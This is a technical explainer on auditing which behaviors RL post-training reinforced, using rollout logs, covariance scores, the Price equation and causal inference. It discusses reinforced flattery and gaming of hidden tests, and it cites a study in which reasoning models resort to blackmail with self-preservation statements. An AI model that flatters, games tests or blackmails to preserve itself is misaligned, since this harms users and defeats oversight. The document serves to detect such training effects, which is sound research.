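# Auditing which behaviors post-training reinforced, using off-policy estimation

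## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and what a run records

A large language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then shapes how it answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader checks a few properties, such as whether the final answer is right, but the optimizer reinforces the response as a whole. Habits that merely accompany high scores, such as a flattering tone or skill at guessing what a hidden test checks, can therefore become more common too.

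An audit of reinforced behaviors uses the logs of a finished training run to try to determine which behaviors the run made more likely, and whether the reward or another part of the training procedure caused the change. Much of the method comes from off-policy estimation, the part of statistics and RL that uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would have performed. Each component of such an audit has been studied, but nobody appears to have published a complete audit of a large run.

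### From a prompt to an update

In RL, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy because it gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A *rollout* is one response that the training system samples from the policy or, for an agent that calls tools over many turns, one whole episode.

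Each rollout earns a *reward*, a number r(x, y). Where a task has a checkable answer, a program can award 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also describes graders that give partial credit for intermediate steps. For responses that no program can check, developers use a reward model, a network fitted to human preferences, or a second language model as judge. Real runs mix these kinds of reward. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes RL with both checkable and judge-scored rewards. TRL, an open training library, accepts several reward functions with a weight for each and by default adds the weighted scores (Hugging Face, *GRPO Trainer* manual page).

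The *advantage* A(x, y) is how much better a response did than expected: its reward minus a baseline, the expected reward on that prompt. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, a correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Since nobody knows the expected reward exactly, training runs on an estimate of it. The policy-gradient update is then

g = average over prompts and rollouts of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

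The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of y fastest, and the optimizer takes a small step along g. This makes a sampled response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) writes several algorithms in this form, using the probability of a correct response as the baseline and a weight on each prompt that depends on the algorithm.

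The update does not depend on why a response was rewarded. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and every term is multiplied by the same advantage, which is computed for the whole response. If the only correct response out of four opens by complimenting the user, the update raises the probability of the compliment as well as the algebra. Over thousands of rollouts, these effects tend to cancel if compliments are unrelated to correctness, but they accumulate if compliments are more common in correct responses, for whatever reason.

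Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. Clay and colleagues include the penalty in their objective, while TRL sets it to zero by default. When used, the penalty also influences the model's updates, but its effect does not appear in any reward column.

The update can act only on responses that the policy produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for writing one particular film quotation and nothing else. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Rewards for partial resemblance can get around this problem, but they also act only on sampled text. A complete archive of rollouts therefore contains every response through which the reward could have changed the model, which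 makes an audit from logs conceivable.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gives each token its own advantage. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second network, the *critic*, predicts future reward from a partial response. A token gets credit if the prediction rises after it and blame if the prediction falls. The trainer combines these changes, over that token and the ones that follow, into an advantage estimate Â, so errors in the critic's predictions carry over into Â. PPO can take several optimization steps on one batch, during which the policy moves away from the version that generated the batch. The trainer therefore computes the ratio ρ of each token's new probability to its old one, and maximizes the average of min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â). The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often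 0.2. With that value, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same prompt (eight by default in TRL) and uses the group's mean reward μ as the baseline. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) uses a version in which every token of a response with reward r gets the advantage (r − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If two responses out of eight are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the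 group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Clipping works as in PPO.

### What an auditor needs from the logs

| Log item | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | On what tasks did the behavior appear? | Comparisons between responses to one prompt, which hold difficulty fixed |
| Full responses, including tool output | Did this rollout show the behavior? | Every behavior that nobody thought to count during the run |
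| The sampler's token probabilities | How likely was this text when the model wrote it? | Exact importance weights, the ratios that turn one policy's records into estimates for another |
| Each part of the reward | Which grader paid for the behavior? | The difference between a reward for correctness and a bonus for style |
| The advantages actually used | How hard did training push this response or token, and which way? | Pushes from the baseline, the critic or normalization |
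| Group number | Which responses shared a baseline? | Any recomputation of GRPO's advantages |
| Checkpoint number | Which version of the policy wrote this? | The order of events: whether a behavior grew before or after the push on it |
| Dropped groups and masked responses | What did the model write that the update ignored? | Correct behavior rates |

An archive's purpose determines how much of this it must hold. Sheng and colleagues found that archived rollouts can reproduce a run's learning curve, and their main method needed only prompts and responses. They also saved the rewards so they could replay the original RL updates, and the probability of each sampled token for importance sampling. An audit needs the most complete record because it has to separate the reward's contribution to the advantage from everything else that entered it.

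An auditor can approximate the token probabilities later by running the saved text through the saved checkpoint. The results may not match the originals because training systems commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Hugging Face warns that the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights, because of numerical precision and hardware-specific optimization. The probabilities the sampler computed are the right ones for analyzing how the data was generated, so they belong in the record. Sampling settings such as temperature do too, since they change the distribution from which the responses were drawn.

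An auditor can recompute GRPO advantages from the rewards, the group numbers and the training configuration. PPO advantages also depend on what the critic predicted at that point in the run, so they can't be recovered unless someone saved the critic or its outputs.

Some rollouts never reach the optimizer. Trainers often discard groups in which every response earned the same reward. Under GRPO these groups have zero advantage, so omitting them doesn't harm a measurement of how strongly the reward reinforced a behavior, but it does distort the measured rate of that behavior. The record will lack prompts that the model always solves or always fails, so a behavior that occurs mainly on easy prompts will look rarer than it is. Trainers can also exclude individual responses. When TRL uses the fast generator vLLM, its default setting masks any response whose trainer-to-sampler probability ratio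 exceeds 3, and the reward log alone would not show this.

### Behavior labels and their errors

Training logs don't record whether a rollout flatters the user or games a test, so the auditor adds a behavior label b afterwards, which is 1 when the rollout shows the behavior and 0 when it does not. A word search can assign this label with little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses paraphrases and picks up quotations. A classifier, usually a small network fitted to hand-labelled examples, handles varied wording better, at least when the wording is like that in its examples. A model grader is a language model given a written definition of the behavior. It can label behaviors that depend on context, such as whether a claimed check took place earlier in the response, but it takes the most compute per rollout.

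All three make mistakes, and those mistakes carry into every later estimate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 1% of rollouts show the behavior, the detector flags 2.9% of rollouts, and about two thirds of those are false alarms. If the true rate then doubles to 2%, the flagged share rises only to 3.8%, so an auditor who relies on the raw counts sees an increase of less than a third.

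The effect of labeling errors on the measured link between behavior and advantage depends on whether the errors are related to the reward. If they are unrelated, the covariance between label and advantage is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 times its true value, which is slightly weak but has the right sign. Errors related to the reward can produce a correlation where no real one exists. For instance, a search for phrases of doubt gets more accidental hits in long responses. If long responses are also more often correct, the label will correlate with reward even when real expressions of doubt do not. The risk is probably greatest when the same language model judges responses during training and labels the behavior in the audit, since whatever misleads it can raise both the reward and the label.

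A detector's error rates can also change during the run, because the policy's phrasing changes. If the detector was tuned on early rollouts, its results may show a change in behavior when only the wording has changed. A sensible precaution is to hand-check random samples of flagged and unflagged rollouts at several checkpoints, counting high-reward and low-reward responses separately.

### What open tools and releases keep

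By default, open training libraries keep much less data than the table lists. TRL logs summary statistics: the mean and spread of each reward function, response lengths, the share of tokens that hit the clipping limits, and the share of samples from groups whose rewards were all the same. It logs the text of responses only if the user turns this on, and then only a sample at intervals. Another option saves responses to an online repository.

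The library verl, which Sheng and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both used, can save each step's rollouts to a directory the user specifies. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a parameter reference from July 2026, lists that setting as empty by default and the interval for saving checkpoints as −1, which means never. The sampler's probabilities are also off by default, and verl's *Config Explanation* notes that users must turn them on before the library can correct for differences between sampler and trainer. A run with these defaults therefore saves neither the rollouts nor the intermediate models needed to regenerate them.

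Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, comes closer. According to the company's *RL Training Outputs*, each run writes a line per rollout with its rewards, its group number and the training step of the model that sampled it. The run also saves its full configuration and a record of code changes. It saves complete transcripts for only four groups per iteration unless the user raises the limit. The iteration records omit groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, but the running totals include their token counts and costs. The standard fields do not include token probabilities or advantages.

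Storage requirements hardly explain these defaults. The mathematics run that Tiwari and colleagues archived had 167.7 million response tokens. Storing each token's identity and probability, at four bytes each, takes about 1.3 gigabytes. They estimate that the public recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model from NVIDIA, involves about 1.46 million rollouts over 178 steps. Even at ten thousand tokens each, those rollouts would need roughly 120 gigabytes.

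Open-model releases publish the prompts and checkpoints from RL but not the rollouts. Ai2's November 2025 announcement of *Olmo 3* offers the "entire model flow", and the technical report releases roughly 100,000 RL prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Checkpoints from the end of each post-training stage are also public, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists them for Olmo 3 and several related models. An outsider can sample from the checkpoints before and after RL and measure how the rate of a behavior changed. To learn what caused the change, the outsider would have to repeat the run, which would be expensive and would produce different rollouts. Tiwari and colleagues cite an estimate that generating rollouts took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

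Agents are harder to rerun because their training environment must still exist. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments, and links to the agent's code, data and model. A simulation that researchers hold themselves should be easier to rerun than the live web.

Full records can let auditors trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire did this for preference training, using Ai2's open post-training materials. The examples in preference training are a fixed dataset that anyone can download. In RL, however, the model generates the examples during the run, and Tiwari and colleagues note that developers usually throw them away.

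Their own release is an exception. Each entry in their archive has the prompt, the response, a right-or-wrong reward, the training step, the prompt's pass rate and the mean log-probability of the tokens. Multiplying that mean by the number of tokens gives the log-probability of the whole response, which is enough to compute weights for whole responses but not for single tokens. GRPO's advantages can be computed from the rewards wherever a group is complete. Not every group is, since the 239,592 responses in the mathematics archive don't divide evenly into groups of 16. The models have 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics or Python problems, which is a narrow setting for studying flattery.

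## Rewarded, reinforced and more frequent: three different quantities

An auditor with labeled rollouts can quickly check whether flattering responses scored higher than the rest. But a higher score doesn't by itself mean that training reinforced flattery, and reinforcement doesn't guarantee that the finished model flatters more. Establishing each of these three things takes different data.

A behavior is *rewarded* on a prompt x if the responses that show it score higher, on average, than responses to the same prompt that don't. The difference is the reward gap,

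D(x) = E[r | b = 1] − E[r | b = 0],

where E is the average over the policy's responses to x. Rewards and labels are enough to estimate it, and it would exist even if nobody ever trained on those rewards.

A behavior is *reinforced* if the updates push its probability up. The covariance score measures the push that comes from rollouts on the prompt itself:

C(x) = E[(b − p(x)) · A],

where p(x) is the behavior rate and A the advantage. The score is positive when the behavior tends to occur in responses with higher advantages. An auditor should compute it from the advantages the trainer actually used.

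A behavior becomes *more frequent* if p(x) is higher after training than before. Measuring this requires only samples from the two checkpoints on the same prompts, without rewards or advantages.

All three definitions hold the prompt fixed because figures pooled across prompts can mislead. Suppose a model flatters in 80% of its responses to an easy prompt and 20% of its responses to a hard one. Whether or not it flatters, it succeeds 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% of the time on the hard one. Across both prompts, flattering responses succeed 74% of the time and the others 26%. Yet flattery has no reward gap on either prompt, and the reward does not reinforce it.

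### From advantages to a behavior rate

For a single prompt, a short derivation links the advantages to the change in the behavior rate. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηA), where η is the step size, and then divides by the total Z so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

π′(y) = π(y) · exp(ηA(y)) / Z.

For a small step, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA and Z is close to 1 + η · E[A]. To first order in η, therefore,

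π′(y) ≈ π(y) · (1 + η(A(y) − E[A])).

Adding up the new probabilities of all the responses that show the behavior gives the new rate:

p′ ≈ p + η(E[bA] − p · E[A]) = p + η · E[(b − p)A].

The last average is the covariance of behavior and advantage, so the rate changes by the step size times the covariance score. Subtracting the same number from every advantage leaves the covariance unchanged, although scores from finite samples can depend on the baseline. If the advantage is the reward minus one baseline per prompt, the score equals p(1 − p) · D. The reward gap D therefore affects the score most when half the responses show the behavior, and very little when almost none or almost all do.

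For example, suppose a behavior appears in 30% of rollouts. Rollouts with it succeed 80% of the time, those without it succeed 50% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1. The reward gap is 0.3, and the covariance between the behavior and reward is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. A step of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0063 to the behavior's rate, moving it from 30% to about 30.6%. The table applies the same success rates and step to other starting rates.

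| Starting rate | Covariance | Rate after one step of 0.1 | Rate once every response succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 1.03% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.063 | 30.6% | 41% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 50.7% | 62% |
| 99% | 0.003 | 99.03% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When 100% of responses show the behavior, its covariance with reward is zero however high the reward is, because there are no responses without it to lose probability. An auditor also couldn't estimate the reward gap, because there would be no responses without the behavior to compare against.

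The last column comes from repeating the update many times. Each update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their proportions stay fixed. Once the failures have disappeared, the behavior's share equals its initial share of the successes, here 0.24 out of 0.59, or about 41%. The remaining responses all have the same reward, so the share stops changing. If a real run with these success rates took the behavior from 30% to 90% on one prompt, the reward acting on separate responses could not account for the whole rise.

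In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, how often a model wrote the quotation after RL depended heavily on how often it wrote it before, even though the reward stayed the same. RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 0.48% to only 10.0%. After they fine-tuned the same model to write the quotation 14% of the time, RL raised the rate to 98.7%. Qwen3-8B never wrote the quotation in 10,000 samples, and it still didn't after RL, while a copy fine-tuned to 42.8% reached 100%. Finite sampling makes low rates even harder to raise, because at 0.48%, fewer than 4% of groups of eight samples would contain the quotation.

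### Where the derivation breaks

The derivation assumes that each response has its own parameter and that the optimizer takes a natural-gradient step, which measures distance by how much the policy's probabilities change rather than how much the parameters change. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that, with separate parameters, this step multiplies each probability by an exponential and renormalizes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) obtains the same kind of update by maximizing estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. An idealized version of PPO also has this form. In *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), each action's log-probability grows in continuous time at a rate equal to the critic's estimate of its advantage.

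Ordinary gradient steps change a response's logit (the raw score behind its probability) by ηπA instead of ηA, even when parameters are separate, so common responses get larger updates for the same advantage. Suppose two correct responses have equal advantages and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The more common one's logit rises four times as much, so its probability grows relative to the other's. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls the ordinary dynamics a "warped" version of the natural ones, because the ratios between equally rewarded options no longer stay fixed. A habit typical of the model's most common correct answers can therefore spread at the expense of other correct answers.

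Language models violate the assumption of separate parameters far more seriously, because all responses to all prompts share the same weights. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the rule for this case. The log-probability of response i changes at the rate

η · Σⱼ Aⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩,

where gᵢ is the gradient of that response's log-probability and the sum runs over the sampled responses. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ measures how far a step that makes response j more likely also makes response i more likely. Similar responses tend to move together, whatever their own advantages.

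The update from one response also changes the likelihood of others, which can reverse the effect of a reward. Suppose a correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and a gradient of length 1, a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5 and a gradient of length 3, and the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The correct response gets +0.5 from its own update and −0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = −1.2 from the wrong one's, so it becomes less likely. The wrong response also becomes less likely, and the lost probability goes to unsampled responses. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that every sampled response loses likelihood when the gradients are similar enough and those of the negative-advantage responses are long enough.

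The same rule applies when response i answers a prompt that was never in the training set. If the weights that produce a behavior on that prompt overlap with those that training strengthened on other prompts, the behavior can become more frequent there even though no grader scored it. A habit of mentioning creatures can spread this way beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. The covariance score for the new prompt does not capture this effect. To estimate it, an auditor needs the gradients, and therefore the checkpoints. Measuring the behavior rate on untrained prompts is simpler, but it doesn't identify which rollouts caused the change.

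The η in the derivation is the change in log-probability per unit of advantage. It is not the optimizer's learning rate, and training logs do not record it. Because η is unknown, covariance scores are better for comparing how strongly training pushes on different behaviors, or at different times in a run, than for predicting how many percentage points a behavior will rise.

### The same equation in evolution

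Evolutionary biologists will recognize the derivation. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait z changes from one generation to the next when individuals differ in fitness w, meaning their number of offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w · Δz]/w̄.

The first term of the Price equation is selection, the tendency of some individuals to leave more offspring than others. The second is transmission, any difference between offspring and their parents. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms as well as natural selection.

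For a language model, the individuals are responses, the trait is the behavior label b, and fitness is exp(ηA). The transmission term is zero because a text keeps its label when its probability changes. The change in the behavior's rate is therefore Cov(b, exp(ηA))/Z, which is exact for a step of any size. In the 30% example, this gives a new rate of 30.62%, while the first-order formula gives 30.63%. With a step of 1, the exact formula gives 35.4% and the first-order formula gives 36.3%.

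*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the Price equation as an accounting correspondence, not a law of evolution, and the same caution applies here. For any two checkpoints, an auditor can define the fitness of a response as its probability under the later checkpoint divided by its probability under the earlier one. The covariance of that ratio with b then equals the change in the behavior rate, whatever caused the change, as long as the earlier checkpoint could produce every response that the later one can. The equation is informative about training only if fitness is tied to the advantages, and the auditor needs evidence for that link.

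Chance matters in both settings. When Clay and colleagues drew every reward at random between 0 and 1, no behavior had a true reward gap, but the models still changed. They trained an Olmo 3 model this way on 100 mathematics prompts and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its score fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. In any finite batch, some behaviors receive higher rewards by chance and the update reinforces them, which is equivalent to what biologists call genetic drift.

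Such accidents need not cancel out, because the first-order formula omits effects that grow with the square of the step. *Exploration vs Exploitation* derives these effects for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. When the first-order effect averages to zero, the expected change in entropy is roughly −η²/2 times the sum of the variance of the advantages and the covariance between squared advantage and log-probability. Entropy falls if common responses have the largest advantages, positive or negative, and it can rise if rare responses do. When Clay and colleagues tested Olmo 3, entropy fell slightly on the 100 mathematics prompts and rose on a broad mix of 10,000 prompts. Their experiment does not establish that this mechanism caused the changes.

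### Tests of the covariance rule on entropy

Entropy is also where researchers have tested the covariance rule most directly. It requires no behavior labels, since anyone with the model's token probabilities can compute it as −Σ π log π. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. A first-order calculation like the one for the behavior rate gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where Δz is now the change in the logits. Entropy falls when the options that were already likely gain the most. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, then replace Δz with its value under a particular algorithm, ηA for a natural-gradient step and ηπA for an ordinary one. They assume separate parameters throughout.

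A reward does not always narrow the distribution. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising one token's logit lowers entropy only if the token's probability exceeds exp(−H), where H is the distribution's entropy. When the model is choosing among four equally likely tokens, that threshold is one quarter. Raising the logit of a token whose probability is below the threshold spreads the distribution out. The threshold is different for a full GRPO step, but a sampled token's effect on entropy is still its advantage times a factor that depends only on the token and the distribution. That factor averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so any systematic first-order change in entropy must come from the covariance between the factor and the advantage. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026)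 derives the same product and compares the predicted effect with measured changes in entropy.

Cui and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. They computed the covariance within each prompt's group, averaged it over the batch and plotted it beside the drop in entropy at each step. Both curves started high and declined together, and the covariance stayed positive while entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's more likely responses were more reliably correct. Cui and colleagues write in the abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly", but the experiment shows only that the curves had similar shapes. Two quantities that both shrink as training settles down would look alike in such a plot even if they were only loosely related.

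A later test found a much weaker relationship. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and recorded the covariance of token log-probability with both A and πA. Both covariances generally had small rank correlations with the change in entropy. The team suspects the optimizer is the reason, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients.

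In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six variants of the training objective. The covariance rule predicted the direction of the entropy change in 95.5% of transitions between neighboring checkpoints. This figure excludes a failed run, in which accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

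The two findings are compatible because they test different links. Yu and colleagues started from the actual logit changes, which determine the change in entropy almost entirely through calculus. They showed that the first-order approximation usually gets the direction of that change right between checkpoints. Jin and colleagues started from the advantages, so their test also depended on whether advantages predict how the logits move. An audit of reinforced behaviors also relies on that prediction, which has weaker support than the step from logits to entropy.

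Interventions give some evidence that the advantages still matter. Cui and colleagues removed 0.02% of tokens from the gradient, chosen at random from those with unusually high covariance, and this kept entropy from collapsing. Jin and colleagues added a control that removed the same share of tokens at random from all those with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.058 with the random removal and 0.209 with the covariance-based one. Removing positive-advantage tokens at random therefore helps preserve entropy, but choosing them by covariance has a considerably larger effect.

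A few tokens can have such an effect because the covariance is very unevenly distributed. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that tokens contributed 0.003 on average, while the top 2% averaged 1.385. The top 2% alone would add about 0.028 to the overall average, so the remaining tokens must cancel roughly nine tenths of that. If behavior scores have similarly heavy tails, an estimate from a small sample of rollouts could change sign depending on which few extreme tokens the sample included.

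## Treating a behavior as a cause of reward

Training reinforces flattery whenever flattering responses score higher, but developers who want to fix the problem need to know why those responses score higher. The grader may reward flattery itself, in which case they need to change the grader. Or the grader may reward only correct answers, and the model may happen to flatter more when it gets the answer right. To distinguish these cases, an auditor has to ask how the reward would differ if the model had answered the same prompt with flattery and without it, which is a causal question.

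### Potential outcomes, confounders and mediators

Statisticians express such questions in terms of *potential outcomes*, the results that would follow from each possible choice. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) explains the idea with HeartSteps, a mobile health trial. The effect of a treatment on one person at one moment is the number of steps they would take in the next half hour with the treatment, Y(1), minus the number without it, Y(0). Only one of the two happens, so researchers can usually estimate only an average effect over many people.

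In an audit, the treatment is the behavior and the outcome is the reward. Let r(1) be the reward a response would earn with the behavior, and r(0) the reward it would earn without it. The average effect is

τ = E[r(1) − r(0)].

The reward gap D(x) equals this effect only if the responses with and without the behavior are otherwise similar in everything that affects the reward.

A *confounder* influences both the behavior and the reward. Prompt difficulty is a confounder if the model flatters more on easy tasks and easy tasks earn higher rewards. A *mediator* is a step through which the behavior affects the reward. Explaining a caveat, for instance, makes a response longer, and the grader may prefer long responses. An auditor should adjust for confounders but not for mediators, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. The *propensity* is the probability of the behavior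 given the confounders, so it equals the behavior rate p(x) when the prompt is the only confounder. It must lie strictly between 0 and 1, a condition called *overlap* or positivity, because otherwise there are either no responses with the behavior or none without it to compare.

### Easy and hard prompts

In the earlier example, flattery had no effect on success. Suppose instead that a behavior occurs at the same rates, 80% on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones, but raises the success rate by ten percentage points on both. Suppose also that half the prompts are easy and half are hard.

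| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the behavior | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Success with the behavior | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Success without it | 85% | 35% | 45% |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The raw difference of 0.40 is four times the true effect of 0.10. Easy prompts account for 80% of the rollouts with the behavior but 20% of those without it. Since the success rate is 50 percentage points higher on easy prompts, this imbalance adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the difference. Comparing rollouts within each kind of prompt and then averaging the differences recovers the true effect, as do inverse-propensity weights and doubly robust estimates.

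The error is even larger for the strength of reinforcement. Across all rollouts, the covariance between behavior and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10. The covariance score on each prompt is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016, about a sixth as much.

Reasoning length is a real example. According to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on harder questions, but among questions of similar difficulty, correct answers were typically shorter than wrong ones. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared responses to the same question. They sampled 16 responses per question from each of ten reasoning models and subtracted the question's averages from each response's length and correctness. For most models, the longer responses to a question were less often correct.

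*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question. On questions the models sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and lower for much shorter or longer responses. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions. If an auditor labels responses only as "long" or "short", the estimated effect of length may therefore depend on the cutoff.

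### Sampling as a randomized experiment

Researchers who study existing records usually worry about unrecorded confounders. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, give the example of readers who choose their own texts. People who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly, so the ratings partly reflect who was reading. Assigning texts to readers at random solves this problem.

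A training run has a similar random assignment built in. Given the text so far, the sampler picks the next token at random with known probabilities, such as 0.3 for "Great" and 0.7 for "The". The task's difficulty can affect these probabilities, but only through the text the model has already seen. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) uses this property to prove that, once the prompt is fixed, the text a generative model produces is independent of the potential outcomes.

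The closest equivalent in medicine is probably the micro-randomized trial, which HeartSteps used. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) explains that such a trial randomizes each participant's treatment hundreds or even thousands of times, with known probabilities, and measures a short-term outcome after each decision. A rollout is like one participant, with a random choice at every token, but the reward often comes only at the end.

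The effect these trials estimate depends on how they assign treatment, because the assignment rules determine what has happened to a participant before each decision. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) argues that this dependence is useful, since the estimate indicates whether giving the treatment more often than the trial did would improve the outcome. The policy gradient likewise measures improvement relative to the current policy. An auditor should therefore expect a behavior's effect to change between checkpoints and be careful about pooling rollouts from different stages of a run.

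The token-level experiment is hard to use in practice. Two rollouts that begin identically soon diverge, so a log of long responses rarely contains the same opening with different continuations. The auditor must either decide which openings are similar enough to treat as equivalent, or load the checkpoint and sample new continuations.

A more fundamental problem is that the sampler randomizes whole texts, while the auditor wants to know the effect of a single trait. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses experiments in which people read randomly assigned descriptions of political candidates. Descriptions that mention military service may also differ from the rest in other ways that matter to voters. Fong and Grimmer (2021) show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that randomizing texts is not enough to identify the effect of one trait. They found that 66% of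 29 survey experiments and 54% of 13 field experiments had "aliased" treatments, meaning the design could not separate the trait under study from others.

Within one prompt, then, the reward gap is the effect of swapping a typical response that lacks the behavior for a typical one that has it. The two responses also differ in whatever else tends to accompany the behavior, so the gap doesn't identify which part of the response earned the reward.

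### Behaviors spread over many tokens

A single random token may determine whether a response opens with a compliment, but not whether the model flatters throughout or checks its work. The recorded token probabilities therefore don't directly give the propensity of such a behavior, which is the total probability of all the responses that would show it. The auditor has to estimate this propensity from labeled rollouts.

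Earlier text can also be a confounder, even within one prompt. Suppose a model makes an early slip in half of its attempts at a problem. It then checks its work in 80% of the attempts with a slip and 20% of the others. After a slip, it succeeds 45% of the time if it checks and 35% if it doesn't. Without a slip, the figures are 95% and 85%. Checking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in both situations, yet attempts with a check succeed only 55% of the time overall, compared with 75% for those without one.

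In this example the reward gap for checking is −0.20, so the first-order formula correctly predicts that checking will become rarer. This happens because the update makes slips rarer. After a slip, the update makes checking more common, because checking then leads to more successes. An auditor who looked only at the overall gap might wrongly conclude that the reward discourages the model from checking its mistakes.

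Avoiding this error requires starting the comparison just before the behavior. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) does this by generating new continuations from chosen points in a model's written reasoning. In scenarios where reasoning models resort to blackmail, it generates 100 continuations per sentence and compares the model's final decisions with and without that sentence's content. Removed content often came back later in different words, so the resampling was repeated until the content stayed out of the whole response.

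Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four resampling attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Statements that set out a plan had larger effects. Deleting a plan statement only once would understate its importance, because the model may write the plan again a few lines later. However, repeated resampling keeps only continuations in which the content never reappears, and these may differ from ordinary continuations in other ways.

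A behavior's influence can also build up slowly. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt with no hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change.

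### Length as cause and consequence

Suppose checking raises the average reward by 0.10, and 0.06 of this comes from making the response longer. The *total effect* of checking is then 0.10, and its *controlled direct effect*, the effect with length held fixed, is 0.04. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies this distinction to reward models, whose scores can depend on superficial features of a response as well as its content. The update depends on the total effect, so an auditor who wants to explain why checking spread should not adjust for length. The direct effect is relevant to whether the grader rewards checking itself.

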